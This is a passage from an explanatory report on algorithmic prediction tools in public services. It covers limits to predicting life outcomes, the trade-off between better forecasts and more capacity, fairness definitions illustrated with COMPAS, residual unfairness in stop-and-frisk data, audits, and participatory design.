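A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan gives a more cautious estimate. It found that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This supports the claim that some judges could do better, but doesn't show how many or by how much.

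The bail study also simulated what would happen if every recommendation by the algorithm took effect, but real judges can ignore a score. Its data end in 2013, and New York has since restricted the charges for which judges can set bail, so the defendants a judge might jail today differ as a group from those the researchers studied.

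## Estimate how predictable the outcome is and what more accuracy is worth

Even with good records and a sensible target, a forecast may not be useful, because the outcome may depend on things nobody recorded or on events that have not happened yet. An agency should estimate how well anyone could predict the outcome from the data it will have. It should then ask whether a better forecast would help more people than spending the same money on something else, such as more places.

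### Early tests of predictability

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. It used data from a study of more than 4,000 families with children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Competitors received 12,942 facts about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and some families' outcomes when the child was 15. They had to predict the outcomes of the other families. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams took part. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes six outcomes: the child's grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), eviction, material hardship, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had joined a job training programme.

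The organisers scored predictions by R², which compares a model's errors with those from predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. An R² of 0.19 means the typical error shrank by only about 10%, since the square root of 1 − 0.19 is 0.9. The best entries were only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables an expert had picked.

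Two years earlier, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had tested COMPAS, the commercial score used to predict reoffending. They recruited 400 people online, gave each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants, and asked which defendants would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS was right 65% of the time, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. COMPAS draws on 137 questions, but Dressel and Farid found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

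When other researchers repeated the experiment with lay people in 2020, they got similar results under similar conditions, but algorithms did better than participants who received no immediate feedback on their guesses. Judges rarely get such feedback, so the original comparison counts less against algorithms than it seems to. The finding about simple formulas has held up better. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review of models that predict reoffending, found that logistic regression, a standard statistical method, performed about as well as more complex techniques.

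### Newer models and larger datasets

These studies predate today's AI models, and the Fragile Families Challenge covered only six outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

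Cantrell and colleagues also compared each chosen model with a regression that used a single fact. The median gain in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the gain was only 0.06. The gain was larger for a teenager's height, where the complex model scored 0.62 and the child's sex alone scored 0.33. However, sex and height percentile at age nine together also scored 0.62.

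They used standard machine learning methods and left out language models. A Dutch contest called PreFer included language models. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey, with known outcomes for 987 people in the training data. A smaller group used government registers, with training data on about 4 million people.

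The contest used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who had a child) and recall (the share of actual parents whom the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | F1 with registers | F1 with survey |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Whether and when people said they wanted a child | – | 0.64 |
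| Language model trained further on life histories | 0.57 | – |
| Best model, built from decision trees | 0.59 | 0.76 |

With the registers, the best model found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it flagged had one. The language model did slightly worse. The table probably exaggerates the advantage over simple models based on basic facts, because several teams chose their thresholds to maximise F1, while the simple models flagged only people with at least a 50% predicted chance of having a child. The survey and register scores also aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both winning models on the same people, the survey model still had smaller errors, despite being trained on far fewer cases.

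*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a mid-sized language model trained on text versions of the lives of about 65,000 people in a German household survey. Given part of a person's history, the model correctly predicted the next recorded event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best conventional model. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%.

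The improvement in timing is large, but the task is easier than the one most agencies face. It guaranteed that another event would follow, and some events follow almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start. An agency usually needs to predict whether a particular event will happen by a certain date. When the next event was the person's death, the model predicted it only 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the best conventional model.

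AI systems now forecast public events about as well as professional forecasters, but these tests show no comparable advance for individual lives. One likely reason is that a model can read plenty of news coverage, polls and expert analysis about an election, while files record little of what matters in a person's life. Text can help where it exists. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models reading essays by British children born in 1958 predicted the children's cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. These results don't establish what the strongest models of late 2026 could do with a rich case file, because PreFer took place in 2024 and the *LifeSentence* researchers used a much smaller model than today's best.

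### Whether the limit lies in data, methods or life

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households, including many whose children's grades had surprised the best model. They divide prediction error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

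Y is the outcome, X is the recorded facts and f(X) is the prediction. The first part, "irreducible error", is the spread of outcomes among people whose records are identical. The second, "learning error", is the squared gap between the prediction and those people's true average. Suppose half the children with identical records have a grade average of 2 and half have 4. Predicting 3 for all of them gives an average squared error of 1, and no method can do better using only those records. Predicting 3.5 raises the error to 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

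The interviews showed why outcomes vary around the predictions. Charles, a boy in the study, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. That term he had moved his online schooling from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. Lola's average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. When she was young and her mother was in trouble, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, but the survey did not measure that kind of support.

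Collecting data on more families would reduce learning error but would not reveal Lola's neighbour. Asking each family more questions might, but the model would then have more to learn from the same number of families. Lundberg and colleagues expect that outcomes will usually be hard to predict from long-running surveys, unless the period is very short or a past outcome is a good guide to the next one.

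Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such outcomes unpredictable. An outcome that is hard to predict from one set of facts may be easy to predict from another, and they argue that nobody can know how close current models are to the limit of what can be predicted. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise conclude that the Fragile Families results don't show that lives are inherently unpredictable, because the sample was small relative to the number of facts used and adolescence is an unsettled time. They cite a study of people in their forties in which predictions of hourly wages reached an R² of 0.53, and another in which models predicted student dropout accurately.

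Sivak and colleagues tried to estimate how much chance in reproduction limits prediction. They simulated a population in which everyone's intentions were known and only biology was left to chance, including how soon a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. A model of that population reached an F1 of 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. Chance in reproduction therefore explains only part of the shortfall. The true limit on accuracy could be lower, because the simulation left out luck in work and relationships, or higher, because some apparent chance may reflect genes or health that researchers could measure.

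The evidence from PreFer suggests that missing information limited accuracy more than weak methods did. Very different models got similar scores, and combining them didn't help. With the registers, training on more than about 100,000 people added little. Asking people whether they wanted a child helped most. Agencies can't always do the same, because people may answer less candidly when the answer affects a benefit or an investigation.

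An agency can judge a tool without settling the philosophical dispute, but it needs to know how well its own records predict the outcome over the relevant period. Fragile Families is only a rough guide because it tested predictions six years ahead, while social services often look ahead by weeks or months, as Cantrell and colleagues note. The agency can ask the developer to compare the full model with simply predicting the average, a rule based on one fact, and a short formula. It can also ask for results from the model trained on half the data. If halving the data barely changes the score, collecting more records of the same kind is unlikely to help.

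### Better forecasts or more places

Suppose a programme has 100 places, and its current model gives 40 of them to people who need help. A better model would raise this to 50. The agency could instead keep the current model and add 50 places. These would go to people ranked lower, so suppose only 30% of them reach someone in need. That is 15 more people, for a total of 55.

In this example, adding places reaches more people than improving the model, but which is the better value depends on cost. If a place costs $2,000, the 50 extra places cost $100,000, or about $6,700 for each additional person in need. The better model reaches ten more people, so it is the better value if it costs less than about $67,000 over the same period. The agency should include data collection, staff training and maintenance in the model's cost.

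Juan Carlos Perdomo turned this comparison into a general measure, the prediction-access ratio, in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023):

Prediction-access ratio = gain from expanding access / gain from better prediction

Here the ratio is 15 / 10 = 1.5. If expanding access costs less than 1.5 times as much as the better model, the existing model is "good enough" for now, and the agency should spend its money on expanding access. Perdomo also shows that the ratio is almost always higher when the benefit is all or nothing, such as finding a job, than when it comes in degrees.

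Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the ratio to programmes that try to find the people in greatest need. Let β be the share of the population in that group and α the share the agency can screen, meaning assess and support. If outcomes and errors follow bell curves, the share of the worst-off whom the agency finds is

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

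Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a point on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the chance that a person's predicted and actual outcomes both fall below those points, when the correlation between the two outcomes is √R².

For example, an employment service might have 1,000 jobseekers, 150 of them at risk, and be able to screen 150 using a model with an R² of 0.15. By this formula, ten more places would find about 2.5 more people at risk, while raising R² to 0.16 would find about one more. The ratio of these gains is about 2.4, so improving the model is worthwhile only if it costs less than adding about four places.

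Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, under conditions common in public programmes, small increases in capacity help at least as much as equal increases in R². This holds, for example, when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is 3% to 50% of the population, and there are no more places than people in that group. When places are very scarce, adding more has a much larger advantage.

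They checked this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a model that predicted how long people would stay unemployed with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening the riskiest 10% of jobseekers found 28% of these cases, and screening 25% found 56%. At both levels, even this weak model found more than twice as many cases as random selection would. But to find 75% of the cases, the service would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers. Over a wide range, extra screening capacity again helped more than an equal increase in R².

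"Equal" increases in capacity and R² are hard to define, because there is no natural way to equate a percentage point of capacity with 0.01 of R². Ten percentage points of capacity could mean adding a great many appointments, while raising R² by 0.1 may be impossible with the available records. An agency can use the theorem to work out how much it should be willing to pay for each, but it needs local prices to decide which to buy.

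Improving prediction can be a better investment than adding capacity when an agency is choosing almost at random, because even a crude model can then help a great deal. In the German data, starting from random selection, adding 0.1 to R² helped more than adding ten percentage points of capacity once the service could screen at least 10% of jobseekers. Better prediction is also the better investment when a model is already nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need. Between these extremes, it is the better investment if places are expensive enough.

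The German analysis also assumes that helping someone who doesn't need it does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for an offer of job counselling but not for an investigation or a night in jail, where every extra "place" can hurt someone. For those decisions, an agency has to count the harm of false alarms, as in a net benefit calculation. Both options also depend on the help having an effect, because finding people in need doesn't by itself improve their lives.

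### Helping whole groups

Sometimes an agency can do without individual predictions by helping everyone in a group, such as giving every pupil in a struggling school a tutor or every household in a poor district a grant. Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt compared this approach with choosing individuals. According to Jacobsen and Kohli's summary of their result in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), choosing individuals does better only when inequality between groups is low and the budget is high.

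Suppose two schools have 100 pupils each, and there is money for 100 tutoring places. A tool could select individual pupils, 90% of whom would need help, but collecting the data would cost as much as 15 places. The remaining 85 places would reach about 77 pupils in need. If 80 pupils in the first school and 20 in the second need help, tutoring the whole first school reaches 80, slightly more than the tool. If 50 in each school need help, tutoring a whole school reaches only 50, so the tool does better.

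The school is a useful guide in the unequal case because it is already a good predictor of a pupil's needs. Jacobsen and Kohli extend the analysis to programmes that must protect privacy and pay for their data. They find that choosing groups is more efficient than choosing individuals when budgets are small, data is expensive, average welfare is low, inequality between groups is high and individual need is hard to predict. Choosing groups also requires less personal information.

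These results assume that everyone in need gains about the same amount from help. They also measure only the total benefit, so they can favour a plan that leaves out the 20 pupils in the second school. An agency might keep a few places for pupils whom teachers refer from elsewhere.

### Acting before the forecast is ready

The agency's forecasts usually improve as it learns more about each person, so it has a reason to wait. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows that waiting can make the choice worse. In the paper's model, each person has a fixed chance of "failing" in every period, for instance by being evicted or dropping out. The agency receives new information about everyone who remains, but the people at highest risk tend to fail first, and the rest are often harder to tell apart.

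Suppose 20 tenants each have a 30% chance of eviction every month, and many others have almost none. The agency has 20 grants that prevent eviction. Using an early, rough forecast, it would give 12 of them to high-risk tenants. If it waited three months, it could identify every high-risk tenant without error, but it would help fewer of them because only about seven of the 20 would still be in their homes.

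Shirali and colleagues find that acting early is better when risks are very unequal or the budget is large. Waiting can be worthwhile when average risk is low and people's risks are similar, because few people are lost while the agency learns to distinguish them. The model doesn't allow for a person's risk changing from month to month, as it can in real life. An agency that can spread its spending over time could help the clearest cases at once and keep some money for later.

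### Categories, point scores and lotteries

Many programmes already choose people by category, for example by putting families with children ahead of single adults or excluding households above an income limit. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argued in 2022 that algorithms in US social policy would usually replace rules like these, not a caseworker's free judgement. They think researchers have paid too little attention to the drawbacks of such rules and to the potential of algorithms to reduce inequality. Officials choose the categories by hand, and a family just above an income limit may get nothing although it needs help almost as much as a family just below.

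One advantage of categories is that applicants can read the rules, check whether an official applied them correctly and argue for different ones. A short decision tree or point score can keep much of this openness while using data to choose the categories. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested a tree that fits on one sheet of paper and sorts each jobseeker into one of at most 16 groups after no more than four questions. Depending on capacity, its value for finding people at risk was only 1–8% lower than the complex model's, and a few more places would make up the difference. An agency considering a complex tool should ask how many extra places would let a simple rule match it.

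Moon and Guha (2026) question ranking itself in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. They compare a strict order, in which the first group gets every place until it needs no more, with a system that reserves a share for each group. Suppose an agency has 100 places for 200 families and 800 single adults. Under a strict order that puts families first, each family has a 50% chance of a place and single adults have none. If the agency reserves 70 places for families and 30 for single adults, each family has a 35% chance and each single adult has a 3.75% chance.

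Moon and Guha show that when places are scarce, a strict order can create large relative gaps between other groups, even without discrimination within each category. In their shelter data from a large North American city, refugees were more likely than others to be in families. If 5% of people in shelters received housing under a strict order, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of non-refugees would get it. A policymaker might see a gap of about one percentage point, but a non-refugee might notice that refugees have a 26% better chance. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults would cut the relative difference to 13%.

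Moon and Guha call this a paradox because a policy meant to distribute scarce help efficiently can intensify people's sense of inequality. The paradox doesn't show that the agency chose badly. If families are in greater danger, reserving places for single adults would leave some of the most endangered people without help. The 70/30 split was arbitrary, and neither measure of the gap shows how much harm each policy prevents. Moon and Guha say they want to make the trade-offs of prioritisation clear, not discredit it. Their argument is most useful against the claim that better ranking can make up for cuts, because the relative gaps can be largest when help is scarcest.

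A lottery gives everyone in it the same chance and needs no forecast. Moon and Guha accept that it can offer stronger procedural fairness, but point out that it may be ethically or politically unacceptable when some people's need is much more acute. A partial lottery avoids most of this problem by drawing lots only among people the model can't reliably tell apart.

There are usually many such people. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) explains that a person's estimated risk is the rate of the outcome among people with the same recorded facts. A developer who chose different facts would put the same person in a different group, which might have a different risk. The ranking of a person near the cut-off may therefore depend as much on the developer's choices as on the person's circumstances.

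Suppose 60 of the 100 places go to people with clearly high scores, and the next 120 people have scores close to one another. A strict ranking gives the remaining 40 places to the top 40 of those 120. If 32% of the 40 are in need, they include about 13 such people. If 28% of the other 80 are in need, a lottery among all 120 would reach about 12. With the lottery, the agency would help about one fewer person in need, and the 80 people excluded by the ranking would each have a one-in-three chance of a place.

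## Apply value alignment methods and see what they leave unchanged

Once an agency has a forecast it considers worth using, it can try to align the tool with the values of the people the tool affects. It can document and audit the model, adjust it so that its mistakes fall more evenly, replace it with one that people can understand, or let the people affected help design it. Most of these methods leave the target, the records and the decision unchanged, so they work best on a tool that is already valid.

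### Two definitions of fairness

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined how COMPAS had scored defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled "high risk". Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label meant a similar chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were true, and *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) explains that the two sides were using different definitions of fairness.

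Northpointe's definition is predictive parity, which requires that flagged people have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. ProPublica's is error rate balance, which requires a tool to make each kind of mistake equally often in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two with an equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

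- p is the base rate, here the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool doesn't flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 30% and 50%.

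| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 500 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 210 | 350 |
| Everyone flagged, if 60% of them reoffend | 350 | 583 |
| Flagged people who don't reoffend | 140 | 233 |
| False positive rate | 140 / 700 = 20% | 233 / 500 = 47% |

A person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the second group, although flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups. This conflict arises with any tool that raises false alarms when base rates differ. In the Broward County data, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

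Chouldechova describes three ways to handle the conflict, and each leaves a different inequality.

| What the agency makes equal | What remains unequal in the example |
|---|---|
| PPV and false positive rate (20%) | The tool misses 30% of reoffenders in the first group and 70% in the second |
| PPV and false negative rate (30%) | False positive rates are 20% and 47% |
| Both error rates (20% and 30%) | A flag means a 60% chance of reoffending in the first group and 78% in the second |

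Chouldechova thinks the third may be best in some cases. Developers can achieve it by setting a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate. Green points out that US anti-discrimination law would often forbid a court from setting an explicitly higher threshold for Black defendants.

How much the inequality matters depends on what happens to flagged people. Chouldechova considers a court that gives them a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is

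Difference = (longer penalty − shorter penalty) × (FPR in second group − FPR in first group)

If flagged people spend 12 months in custody and others spend none, the difference is 12 × (0.467 − 0.2), or 3.2 months. Long criminal records explained only part of such gaps in Broward County. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds that a defendant who did not reoffend had a high-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

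### Equal error rates on a faulty target

All of these calculations treat the recorded outcome as the true one. Chouldechova warns that this assumption may be wrong for crime, citing FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some defendants who count as false positives may have reoffended without getting caught. If police catch offenders more often in one group than in another, a fairness test can give misleading results.

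In the earlier example of two districts with 1,000 children each, 100 children in each district come to harm, but officials record only 30 cases in the first and 60 in the second. A hypothetical tool finds 80% of the recorded cases in each district and flags nobody else.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases found | 24 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| False negative rate, according to the records | 20% | 20% |
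| False positive rate, according to the records | 0% | 0% |
| PPV, according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| Share of all harm found | 24% | 48% |

The tool satisfies both predictive parity and error rate balance, which it can do because it never raises a false alarm. Yet it is twice as likely to flag a harmed child in the second district as one in the first.

No fairness test on these records could reveal the problem. The records would look the same if only 30 children in the first district and 60 in the second had come to harm, and then the tool would treat the districts equally. The county could instead require the tool to flag the same share of children in each district, a rule known as statistical parity. This would be a sensible correction if harm were equally common in both districts, but a mistake otherwise. The county has to find out whether harm is equally common before it can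 choose a fairness rule.

Coston and colleagues argue that an agency that leaves problems like this in place may find it difficult or impossible to align the finished model with people's values, and that trying can backfire. Suppose an earlier version of the tool found 24 of the 30 recorded cases in the first district and 36 of the 60 in the second, or 80% and 60%. The county considers this unfair to the second district, so it adjusts the thresholds until the tool finds two-thirds of recorded cases in each, while still flagging 60 children in total. The tool now finds 20 cases in the first district and 40 in the second. As a share of all harm, recorded or not, that is a fall from 24% to 20% in the first district and a rise from 36% to 40% in the second. The adjustment has therefore moved attention away from the first district, where the tool was already finding a smaller share of the harm.

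### Fair to the people in the sample

Even with a good target, a fairness adjustment may work only for the people in the records. Suppose two groups each have 400 innocent residents. In each group, a predictive tool rates 100 as very suspicious, 100 as somewhat suspicious and 200 as not suspicious. In the first group, police have stopped only the 200 rated very or somewhat suspicious. In the second, they have stopped all 400.

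The developers want the tool to target the same share of innocent people in each group, so they choose thresholds that target 50% of the innocent people in each group's police records. The tool therefore targets only people who look very suspicious in the first group, but also those who look somewhat suspicious in the second. When police use the tool on everyone, it targets 100 of the 400 innocent residents in the first group and 200 of the 400 in the second, so the correction has not removed the earlier harshness towards the second group.

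Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions, and that it harms the group that past decisions treated more harshly. They tested the idea on records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a person suspected of carrying an illegal weapon had one, then set thresholds so that it would target 11% of innocent people in each racial group.

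Among people whom police had stopped, the model targeted innocent people in each group at equal rates. But Kallus and Zhou estimated that across the whole city, it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. A stricter adjustment, which also equalised the share of armed people the model missed, reduced these gaps but did not remove them.

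Reweighting can help. Kallus and Zhou used census data to give more weight to groups that police had stopped less often than their share of the population would suggest. Developers can then equalise the reweighted error rates. But police keep no records of the people they don't stop, so the researchers had to assume that, within each precinct and racial group, those people resembled the ones police did stop. That assumption is doubtful because officers are supposed to stop people who look suspicious, so the citywide figures are rough estimates.

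Allegheny County is in a better position because it has records on the families it chose not to investigate. It could use them to estimate the tool's error rates for all reported children, if screeners' decisions didn't depend on signs of danger missing from the records.

### Models that people can understand

An agency can also replace a complex model with a short formula or a few rules that people can follow. Wang and colleagues cite research in which well-designed, hand-calculated formulas were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. Disclosing the formula lets people check their own scores and can reveal defects in the tool, as it did with Idaho's Medicaid formula.

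But a rule can be easy to understand without being good. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes a hypothetical coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Everyone can understand the rule and check that the coach follows it, but it does nothing to help the team win.

A clear rule also doesn't help much when people can't supply the facts that matter. The chapter describes an assessment for a state-provided caregiver that included a question about foot problems. An assessor recorded that one applicant had none, because the applicant was an amputee. Someone reading the form could see exactly how the mistake arose, but the form had no place for the fact that would have corrected it.

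Wang and colleagues describe a fictional state, West Dakota, that lets teenagers drive only if a model rates them as low risk. Those who are rejected can appeal, but their appeals don't succeed because they don't know why they were rejected. With a simpler model, a teenager could at least see that living in a poor neighbourhood had counted against her. She could then object to the rule, but she still wouldn't get a licence unless the state changed it.

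### Documents, checklists and audits

Other methods leave the model alone and ask its developers to explain or examine it. Coston and colleagues review the main ones.

| Method | What people do | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards and datasheets | Developers describe where a model or dataset came from and which uses suit it | Developers know its faults, and users will read about them |
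| Checklists | Staff confirm that they have considered fairness and ethics | The agency will use the tool once staff have ticked every box |
| Internal audits | A team examines the project throughout its development | The team has enough time, money and independence |
| Impact assessments | Developers consider how the tool could affect society, especially marginalised communities | The tool will do roughly what they expect |

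These documents can help with earlier checks. For example, a datasheet that states who is missing from the data could alert an evaluator to selective labels. But such documents mostly represent the developers' point of view, as Coston and colleagues note. Their paper also describes what the methods are meant to achieve but gives no measurements of whether people get better decisions as a result.

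The researchers' main criticism of checklists is that using one presumes the agency will deploy the tool. Staff are in effect asking, "have we performed all the steps necessary before releasing the model?" They may brush aside doubts to finish the list, and yes-or-no questions also discourage discussion. The researchers want agencies to ask instead whether a model is appropriate in this setting at all.

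A thorough audit or impact assessment could include that question. In 2019, Canada made impact assessments compulsory for government agencies that use algorithms. Coston and colleagues expect a comprehensive assessment to cover validity, since an invalid tool may do harm. The internal audit procedure they examined does not focus on validity, and they think it could be too expensive for a small team in a public agency.

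The researchers propose a set of open questions for the agency to answer, starting with a description of the decision and then covering the target and the data. If the agency published its answers, residents could judge more than whether the tool looked reasonable. An independent board could also review the answers, although its members would have their own biases. The method is only an outline that the researchers had not yet tried with agencies, and they say it would not be enough by itself to justify a tool.

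The best evidence for audits is the study by Obermeyer and colleagues of the health care tool that predicted cost instead of illness. The researchers were investigating racial bias and found a faulty target, which shows that a fairness audit can also reveal a validity problem. They found it by comparing the tool's scores with patients' illnesses. An audit that compared scores only with later costs would have found little wrong. Auditors should therefore look for disparities in at least one outcome that the developers didn't train the model to predict.

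### Whether biased tools are easier to correct than biased people

Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers on that study, drew a hopeful lesson from it. His *New York Times* article *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) compares the study with an earlier experiment on hiring, in which he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. A white-sounding name increased calls for interviews by 50%. The experiment took months of covert work and did not show which employers were discriminating. There was also no easy remedy, since training people to recognise their implicit bias has a modest effect at best.

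With the health tool, the researchers could examine scores for a huge number of patients and map the racial differences. The researchers and the manufacturer then each built a prototype of a corrected version. The researchers also offered health systems free help building a less biased tool, and many accepted. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan had argued in earlier work with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that using an algorithm also has the advantage of forcing an institution to be explicit about how it trades one value against another.

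The argument depends on outsiders being able to inspect the tool. Mullainathan says algorithms can reduce discrimination only with "proper regulation", which the United States lacked when he wrote. He wants developers to keep the data they use to build and test a tool, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it. The health tool was also unusually easy to fix, because a better target was already being recorded.

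The textbook chapter questions the comparison between a tool and a prejudiced manager. It says that the important decisions now made with machine learning were rarely left to one person's judgement. Institutions made them through formal procedures, which often gave people reasons and a chance to appeal. They developed these protections because individual officials can be biased and inconsistent. On this view, an agency should also compare its tool with a well-run procedure that includes the right to appeal.

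Reducing a tool's bias also doesn't show that it predicts well. Fortune (2019) reported on a study of 19 companies that sell hiring software. Manish Raghavan, who led the study, said these companies tell customers that their workforces will become more diverse, which may be true but doesn't guarantee that the software recommends the right people. An employer could raise the share of women it interviews by choosing women at random, but this wouldn't help it identify who could do the job.

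Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) called the opposing camps "bias-fixers" and "bias-blockers". The bias-blockers think AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions. According to the textbook, arguing about bias can backfire on them. If critics attack a tool for treating groups unequally, a company can equalise the results and declare the problem solved. But making facial analysis equally accurate for every race wouldn't reassure someone who fears that a government will use it for oppression.

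Mullainathan is probably right that a biased algorithm is easier to study and change than a biased workforce, if auditors have access to the algorithm. This is a good reason to repair a tool with a sound purpose, but a weaker reason to adopt a tool in the first place, because an agency that can correct the bias in its forecasts may still be forecasting the wrong thing.

### Letting people help design the tool

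In participatory design, the people a tool affects help decide how it will work. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year trying this with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food to organisations that serve people in need. Employees had been choosing a recipient for each donation. They tended to remember organisations they had chosen recently, so they unintentionally sent 70% of the donations to 20% of the organisations.

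According to lecture slides by Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers, the participants were three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers. Each built a model of their own priorities, such as how much a short drive should count against a high poverty rate. They could write scoring rules or let a computer learn the model from their choices between pairs of possible recipients.

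For each donation, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations, and a method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three organisations, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose two models rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. B wins with six points, ahead of A with five and C with four, although only one model put it first. The real system also weights votes differently depending on the group. It then shows its top choices to an employee, who makes the final decision.

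Lee and colleagues tested the system by simulating 1,760 past donations.

| | Employees' choices | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, from 0 for equal to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate in the areas receiving food | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance to deliver | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more food to poorer areas without making volunteers drive further. A random choice would have spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but wouldn't have favoured poorer areas. These gains come from a simulation that included only some of the practical limits employees face. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes a similar ranking, which favours organisations that are nearby or haven't received food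 for a while.

The process also showed the employees that they disagreed about which organisations to favour, and that some volunteers minded long drives less than the employees had assumed. All the participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy. But one volunteer trusted the nonprofit less afterwards, because its employees gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

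Participation suited this problem because the participants were mainly choosing between values. The system uses facts such as distance and the local poverty rate without forecasting anything about a person, and the participants could decide how much each fact should matter. Parents and caseworkers could likewise help a county decide how many unnecessary investigations it should accept to find one more child in danger. They could also point out that a removal may not mean a parent was harming the child, but voting on the weights wouldn't make removals a better measure of harm.

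Agencies rarely give participants this much control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on "participatory AI" and drew on interviews with 12 of their authors. Most projects asked people about particular settings and did not let them make the key design decisions. In such a project, parents might help choose the threshold for a child welfare score but have no say in whether the county uses the score at all.

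People can still reject a tool outright. Lee and colleagues describe software that would have changed school start times in Boston, partly to reduce racial disparities. Its developers and the city's policymakers had not considered other things that mattered to the community. Residents protested and the city never adopted the software, but by then the proposal was already finished. An agency that wants participants to help judge whether a tool is suitable should involve them before it commits to building one and agree that they may say no.

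### Changing the decision instead of the score

Green argues that debates about fairness focus too narrowly on the score. Suppose a court has a perfect tool for the two groups with base rates of 30% and 50%. It flags exactly the 300 people in the first group and the 500 in the second who would reoffend. It makes no errors, so it satisfies both predictive parity and error rate balance. If the court jails everyone the tool flags, it will still jail far more people from the second group.

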